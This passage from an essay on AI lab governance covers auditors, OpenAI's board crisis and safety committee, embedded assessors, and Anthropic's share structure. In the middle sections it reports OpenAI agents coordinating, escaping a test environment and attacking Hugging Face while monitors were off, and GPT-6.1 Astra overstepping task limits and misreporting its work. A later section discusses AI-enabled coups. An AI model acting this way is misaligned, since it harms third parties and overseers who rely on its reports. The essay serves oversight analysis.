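| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Evidence that people use the controls in practice |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results | Any real assurance about the model, and much of it about the systems |

Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by limiting how long auditors have access and recording what they do. OpenAI, for example, let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, inspect the written reasoning of two models for a limited time. If a company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues think the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't check.

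They prefer an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Outsiders might consider a purely internal team to be marking its own homework, while an outside firm would know the company less well and might also be selling it consultancy. (OpenAI and Anthropic have separately admitted embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access close to an employee's.)

The pace of AI releases is a serious problem for auditors. High-risk areas in other industries typically get an audit once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, roughly half the time between releases. Automated checks could run continuously, but someone would have to check the software, which Gomez and colleagues acknowledge could create an "infinite regress".

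The proposal is a sensible adaptation of what banks do, but no results from AI companies support it yet. Its main limit is that internal auditors can report a dangerous release but can't stop it. Unless the board is willing to act on their findings, a company that has auditors but no strong safety function would be in much the same position as Pennsylvania with its Council of Censors. AI companies also often pay employees partly in shares, so an auditor paid this way could lose money by delaying a successful product.

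### The deadlines in the White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed on dates for creating some of these checks. They did so at a meeting with the US administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord they had signed with the White House in September 2026 contained no deadlines.

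By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a timetable for technical controls meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

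The internal team resembles a bank's risk function, and the external auditor does part of internal audit's job. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. As announced, they also leave out most of what the bank cases suggest is important. They don't give the team or the auditor the power to stop a release, or prevent a chief executive from dismissing either after an unwelcome finding.

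The companies will choose their own auditors, as Wirecard did, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The board committees could reduce this problem if they alone hired, paid and dismissed the auditor. If they also had to approve any change in the leadership of the safety team, the safety staff would have roughly the protection that the Basel Committee recommends for a bank's chief risk officer, though that protection would still depend on how independent the board is.

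## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee

A board can protect safety staff only if it can stand up to the chief executive. OpenAI's board tried in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him had left the board.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of all humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, with a cap on investors' returns, to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Unlike a German supervisory board, which shareholders and employees elect, OpenAI's board chose its own successors, and nobody outside it could vote its members out. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. Formally, the board was close to a supreme guardian within the company, although state attorneys general could take it to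 court for misusing a charity's assets.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outsiders. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman. According to *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024), they said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which they thought threatened OpenAI's mission. Their announcement gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day.

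The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but she soon began working to bring Altman back. Two days later the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman and Brockman a new research group there.

On 20 November OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

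The directors relented late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had investigated his dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about product safety.

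### Why the directors lost

The directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman. But OpenAI's value lay mainly in its staff, its models and the computers that Microsoft supplied. The staff could leave, and Microsoft already had a licence to use the models. If everyone who signed the letter had left, OpenAI would have had fewer than 70 employees.

The directors also had trouble getting information. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety procedures. The outside directors relied heavily on a 52-page memo from Sutskever, who later testified that much of his material had come from Murati. They could not easily show the staff this evidence without exposing its sources. So the employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four directors who would not explain their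 actions.

The directors had not won over any allies beforehand. They told Microsoft only minutes before the announcement and had not made sure that Murati would support them if the staff objected. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many also trusted Altman and thought the board was destroying the company, so money was probably not their only motive.

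Most of the conditions for a working check were present. The outside directors had blocking power and no shares in the company, and Altman alone could not dismiss them. But they lacked strength comparable to his. Their main power, dismissing him, was also too drastic. Madison had the same worry about giving a president an absolute veto. A director who suspects that a chief executive is hiding something might first demand documents or delay a product. These steps do less harm if the suspicion is wrong, and they give the staff time to hear the reasons.

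Microsoft and OpenAI's employees together settled the dispute over who would be chief executive, though neither had a legal right to choose. Microsoft's offer to hire every employee made their threat to resign much more credible.

### A committee that can delay a release

The new board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members included Taylor, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman, five senior employees and Altman, who ran the company the committee was reviewing (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

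That September, Altman and the employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could now delay a model's release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

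The power to delay a release is easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive. A delay costs money, but it doesn't force the staff to take sides, and the company can release the model later. Doing nothing is also fairly safe when the company is deciding whether to release a model, as it is when a bank's two directors disagree about a loan. It is less safe when a model is already running inside the company.

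The committee's weakness was again its access to information. It depended on company leaders to brief it about test results, and although it could also meet safety staff, the company employed them.

At first outsiders could not tell whether the committee used its power. When O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, asked whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. Kolter later testified in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back.

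This testimony is fairly good evidence that the committee's power is real. It also appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that criticises OpenAI's restructuring and had little reason to flatter the committee. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked the company to give up very much.

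### The agreements with Delaware and California

OpenAI wanted a more ordinary corporate structure so it could raise more money. It needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, because both supervise charities. Musk and several campaign groups opposed the change.

In October 2025 both states agreed not to object. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest.

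The foundation kept control of the company under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Only the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. On questions of safety and security, these directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not what shareholders would gain or lose. The safety committee remains a committee of the foundation's board. It can stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter is not on the company's board but may attend all of its meetings.

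Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. That was a little too strong even then, since the 2023 dismissal was an attempt to do so. But the attempt failed, and the people behind it were no longer in charge.

The bigger problem is that the foundation's board and the company's board have nearly the same members. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but most of those voting would be dismissing themselves. Wirecard had a similar overlap between its own supervisory board and its bank's. One advantage is that directors who sit on both boards should know what the company is doing, which the outside directors in 2023 often did not.

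Delaware required the foundation's board to be partly separate from the company's. Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, had to be off the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Two directors can object and ask questions, but they cannot outvote the rest of the foundation's board.

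Not For Private Gain complained that Kolter was still the only such director by September 2026. OpenAI had meanwhile added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer, to both boards. Customers have reason to make sure OpenAI is honest about its products, but also to want its next model soon.

The attorneys general are now the most important authority above the board. OpenAI must give them advance notice of major changes in governance, and they can enforce the commitments it made to them. But they take no part in daily decisions and can act only on what they find out. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the foundation's right to appoint directors and the committee's power over releases would remain in place after the sale.

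### The Hugging Face attack and the preparedness team

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. The account shows that power over releases helps little with an unreleased model.

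OpenAI had received warnings. In May, a team there noticed agents communicating but did not understand why it mattered. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a test and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The software that monitors models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

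It is unclear whether anyone told the safety committee about these warnings before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation. But the committee's members are part-time, whereas NASA's safety officials before the Columbia accident worked at the agency full time. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the members supervise the company.

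Another dispute began in August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the two sides agreed that senior staff within existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biological risk, and the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

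The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as disbanding a team. Putting specialists where the work happens can help them notice problems earlier. But if no single group assesses the combined risk, the committee may find it harder to learn about dangers that involve several specialities, such as a model that is good at hacking and also tends to escape its tests. Jain could combine the specialists' findings, but the committee would then be relying on one manager for that assessment.

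### Paul Christiano's appointment and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the safety committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions, and he later evaluated AI models for the US government. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he seems to be the second separate director that Delaware required. His appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline. He kept his government post but agreed to stay out of all model evaluations there, and out of anything that concerns OpenAI.

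Christiano's appointment gave the committee a second AI expert who was already willing to criticise the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the danger of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He also said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices, and that the public should judge the company by verifiable results.

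On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the limits of its task and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

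OpenAI presented scrapping Astra 6.1 as the company's own decision, and Jain, a manager, explained it. The safety committee may have been involved, but there is no public sign that it had to force the decision. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" choice but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public.

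The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence that the checks on them work, because a check matters most when managers want to go ahead. Managers may have held back partly because they expected the committee to refuse, but they also had commercial reasons to avoid releasing a deceptive model two months after the Hugging Face disclosure.

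### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, alleging that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to the safety committee and two other advisory groups at OpenAI.

In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied acting outside their jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI had been writing its policies as the investigation went on, and that he had tried to follow them. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive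 details before sharing documents.

Wang, by contrast, had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to end her access, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, she said, reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company called the fired researchers' conduct a significant breach of trust and said their firing had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also sent its staff a memo about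 the letter.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evidence. A company that builds dangerous technology needs to protect its secrets, and working on safety does not excuse a serious leak. The main factual disagreement is whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI could help settle it by publishing the relevant policies and their dates.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other researchers from talking to outsiders. The three said former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the previous week. Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS raised the same problem, because the company decided whether a safety employee who might criticise it had misbehaved. OpenAI's safety committee could review dismissals of safety staff, as the Basel Committee wants bank boards to do for chief risk officers. It could examine the evidence in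 private.

### Terms for the embedded assessors

On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Ten days later the company published principles for this work, including time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as a reason to back away from the promise.

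On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for each, and two of the assessors published their own terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, then two public reports |
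| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that uses rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, without payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's assessors can criticise OpenAI but cannot publish everything they learn. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce controls what its report says, while OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is an important gap because the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model. Transluce can, however, disclose which requests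 OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research also has the right to explain the limits of its work, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But if an employee tells an assessor something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

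Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but pointed out that OpenAI had linked it to the White House accord rather than to Altman's stronger pledge.

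Lama Ahmad of OpenAI replied that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. The company also told NPR that there were no standards for such work yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

These terms are still better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results before it could be published. Apollo's new agreement does not let OpenAI demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

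The four assessors are not equally independent. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work looked much like a contract job for OpenAI. But he mentioned a report that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that the company values its independence.

The most useful term may be that the safety committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take complaints directly to the committee. In 2023 the directors had to rely on what a few executives told them in private, but the committee will now get evidence from people who do not work for the chief executive. The assessors cannot stop anything themselves, but unlike the Pennsylvania censors, they report to a body that can. Their findings will matter only if the committee has time to read them and is willing to act on them.

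### Protecting safety staff like independent officials

Caputo had proposed a more permanent solution in 2024, modeled on American independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the bank does not depend on Congress for money. These protections are meant to stop a president from, for example, overheating the economy before an election.

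OpenAI's preparedness team reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to report a danger to the company's leaders and the board and could recommend precautions. The leaders then decided what to do, and the board could overrule them. But Altman appointed the group's members after consulting the board, they rotated every year, and the company's published framework did not protect them from removal. The board therefore depended on people chosen by the executive it was supposed to check for its information.

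Caputo suggested requiring the board's approval for appointments to the safety groups, protecting their members from removal, and making their funding independent of the company's growth. He acknowledged that these changes would slow decisions and take money from other work.

A follower of Hamilton would object to the loss of speed. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* has since weakened the model Caputo was copying, but a company can still adopt it. The Court's reasoning rested on a president's accountability to voters, and the public does not elect OpenAI's chief executive. Caputo also thought that a safety team's aims differ from a company's profit motive, while an agency and a president may share the same aims.

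Caputo reports that Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School considered the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic unlikely to restrain the profit motive. In Tallarita's view, a chief executive will get rid of any internal safety team unless something in the company's basic structure can counterbalance them. Protection from dismissal doesn't help if the board that grants it can later withdraw it, or if the chief executive can get the board replaced.

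The events of 2023 support Tallarita, as Caputo concedes. By October 2024 almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers had left. Caputo proposes protecting both the board and the safety staff, with the staff informing the board and the board protecting the staff. This would help in ordinary disputes, but it would probably not have saved the directors in 2023, when most of the workforce opposed them.

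The 2025 agreements partly meet Tallarita's objection because the attorneys general can enforce them, so Altman's allies could not cancel the commitments by replacing the directors. The agreements protect the committee's powers, but not the jobs of researchers who might tell it about a problem.

### When leaders need fewer people

OpenAI's staff could reverse the board's decision in 2023 because the company could not function without them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argued that AI could remove this kind of check. People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI systems that can do the same work might be loyal to a single leader. The paper applied this argument to the heads of AI companies as well as governments, since a chief executive with enough capable AI would no longer need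 employees who might resign, refuse or warn someone.

A dishonest project can be much less likely to be exposed if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 50 employees, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only five people, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. This assumes that each employee decides independently. In reality, people influence one another, and a leader would choose the most loyal employees, which is much easier when the project needs five people rather than 50.

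Staff have restrained technology companies before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Google's leaders would have had less reason to give in if they could have replaced those employees with software.

The 2023 case complicates the argument because OpenAI's employees protected the chief executive from the board by threatening to leave. If AI had been able to do their work, that threat would have been weaker and the directors might have won. Automation therefore strengthens whoever controls the AI systems, which in practice would probably be the chief executive but need not be. Directors meet occasionally, while executives and their staff control the passwords and the computers. To cut off a dismissed chief executive's access, the board would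 need a person or an AI system to carry out the order.

Staff refusal is also an unreliable check on commercial haste, because employees who own shares benefit from the company's growth. Three employees are much easier to replace than 700, as the dismissals in October 2026 showed. But employees don't act only for money. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 people at OpenAI signed the 2026 petition for an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development.

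Automation would remove employees as a source of information as well as labour. Murati and Sutskever told the directors things about Altman that management was unlikely to report. An AI system could also report misconduct to the board, and Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build systems that refuse to help anyone seize power. But someone has to write and check the AI's instructions, so the people who train it would need oversight too. Current models are also unreliable overseers. OpenAI's agents worked together to escape their tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at reporting what it had done.

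The argument is therefore persuasive for a future company that needs very few people, but less so for OpenAI in 2026. Until automation is nearly complete, the few specialists whom AI cannot replace may even have more influence than before. That period could be short. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though his own forecast ranges from several months to several years.

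A board that wants to keep some of this check could require several people to approve each large training run and each change to the company's monitoring, no matter how much of the work AI does. At least some of these people would need protection from being fired by the chief executive, and the board would have to make the rule while the company still depends on its staff.

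## Anthropic's divided votes and shared risk decisions

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It divides power among more groups than OpenAI does. An outside trust elects most of the board, the founders control most other shareholder votes, and employees vote on a few protected matters. Decisions about dangerous models are made separately, and the chief executive needs a second official to agree to them.

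Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The main public account of who controls the company is its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed with American regulators on 26 October. Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's benefit.

### Five kinds of share

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
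|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees, except the founders | A few specified protections | None |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The other 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
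| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the trust's votes to the founders', because the two decide different questions. The trust chooses four of the seven directors. The founders choose the other three and settle general matters, such as shareholder proposals. Public holders of Class A shares can vote too, but they lose whenever the founders agree among themselves.

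The founders had no extra votes until 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the company was preparing the new share to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly 10% of the company, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Doing so will not reduce their 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

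### How firm the trust's majority is

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

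According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they don't profit if it releases a model too early. This meets half of Madison's requirement about motives. The other half is that officials should lose something personally when another body encroaches on theirs. A trustee whom management ignores loses some influence and perhaps some reputation, which may or may not be enough to make them fight a successful chief executive.

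The trust can also lose its majority on the board. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Jay Kreps, one of the four directors chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. For more than four months, the trust's directors therefore could not outvote the others, and only the trust could restore their majority.

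The new charter may have another weakness. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of the trust's seats has additional approval requirements. If someone else must approve the fourth director and refuses, the trust is back to three of six directors.

The founders also have influence over the rest of the board's work. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chairs the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that she sits on its nominating and governance committee too. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that job, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust elects most of the board. The trust's power has therefore made it easier for an executive to help select directors.

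### When the founders disagree

The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

Suppose one founder has left, the remaining six divide three to three over a shareholder proposal, and 70% of the Class A votes are in favour. The founders' 50.1% of the total vote then splits in the same proportion, with 35.1% for and 15% against. Adding the Class A votes gives 70% for and 30% against, the same result as if the Class F share did not exist. The founders' own Class A shares count in the Class A vote, but outside investors hold most of the rest.

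This is a sensible way to handle deadlock, because it needs no superior to break the tie and gives founders who want to keep outsiders from deciding a reason to settle their differences first. However, even if three of the seven founders thought a proposal reckless, the other four would still cast the whole 50.1%.

The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year, so a hostile investor could not replace them all at once. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it after that.

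### Who can enforce the trust agreement and who can override it

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes Anthropic's as a purpose trust under Delaware law, which trustees manage for a goal instead of for particular people. The trust is meant to help everyone, so it has no particular beneficiaries who could sue.

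The trust agreement lets the trustees, Anthropic and Founder LLC enforce it. Outside shareholders can do so only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares, have held them for a year, and keep them until the lawsuit ends. Someone who bought shares on the first day of trading could not qualify before November 2027. Anthropic expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so very few investors could afford a stake that large.

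This gap is serious because the trustees could become passive and reappoint whichever directors management likes. Anthropic and the founders could sue, but they might be happy with passive trustees, and the only other enforcers are the trustees themselves. Anthropic was never a charity, so it doesn't have the supervision by state attorneys general that OpenAI's foundation has.

Delaware law gives shareholders a separate remedy. Anyone with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the public purpose. Such a suit would be hard to win. ABC News reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

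Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. In 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could similarly change the trust without the trustees' consent. There is good reason to have such an override, because trustees choose their own successors and a group that lost its judgment could otherwise control the board indefinitely.

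But Madison's first objection to Jefferson's plan for conventions applies here too, because the override does not protect a body when the other two combine against it. The employees' Class E shares are supposed to make that harder, since the founders cannot act alone. In 2023, however, nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board. Employees who hold Anthropic stock might do the same if the trust's directors blocked a profitable model. They might also refuse, since many people join Anthropic out of worry about AI.

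### The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer

None of these shares carries a vote on whether to release a model. That decision falls under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks. Under it, Anthropic prepares Risk Reports about its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans for development or release are acceptable.

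If the decision is truly joint, either of them can block a release. This avoids the worst problem of having co-chief executives, because holding a model back for a few weeks is usually safer than leaving a company without a strategy.

The officer's protection from the chief executive is much less clear. The policy treats the officer as a member of staff, and there is no publicly known rule that only the board or the trust may appoint or remove this person. Without such a rule, ordinary company practice applies, so the board can replace any officer and the chief executive usually chooses senior staff. An officer in this position can be dismissed, as Paul Moore was at HBOS.

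Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024. Both are founders, who are harder to pressure than ordinary employees because they are rich and well known in the field and have a say in how Founder LLC votes. Kaplan is therefore in a position to refuse, but he may be less inclined to because he helped build the company and has worked with Dario Amodei for many years. An outsider would bring a fresh view but would be much easier to dismiss.

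The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk, given the dangers that other companies' AI already poses. The extra check belongs here because, even if the argument is true, several companies can use it at once, each citing the risk from the others, and then none of them ever stops.

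This rule also helps reconcile two descriptions of the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but under the registration statement the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can block a Risk Report of this kind, but they have no general veto over releases.

The policy is also easier to change than the share classes. It is a company document outside the charter, so the founders and other shareholders do not have to vote on a new version.

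### A risky release, body by body

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic plans to release a model in two weeks. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests whether models could help attackers, finds that this one can break into hospital networks and that skilled users can sometimes get around its safeguards. The chief executive wants to release it anyway because a competitor is about to launch a similar model.

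The red team learns of the danger first. It can report what it found and argue for a delay, but it cannot stop the release.

The Responsible Scaling Officer sees the findings next and can block the release by declining to call the risk assessment adequate. If that happens, the chief executive has to add safeguards, restrict who can use the model, or persuade or replace the officer. Replacing the officer two weeks before a launch would be hard to hide from the directors.

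If the officer agrees with the chief executive, their reasoning determines who else gets a vote. The board and the trust must both approve the release if the two rely heavily on the competitor's model, but neither has to if they argue instead that the safeguards are good enough. Because the same two people judge the assessment, they have some freedom to choose the argument that avoids a vote. A stricter rule would let the board's safety committee decide which category a report belongs in.

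The board can forbid the release in any case, because a chief executive works under its direction. But nothing guarantees that the board will be asked. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a decision. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are the directors best placed to find out. They are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

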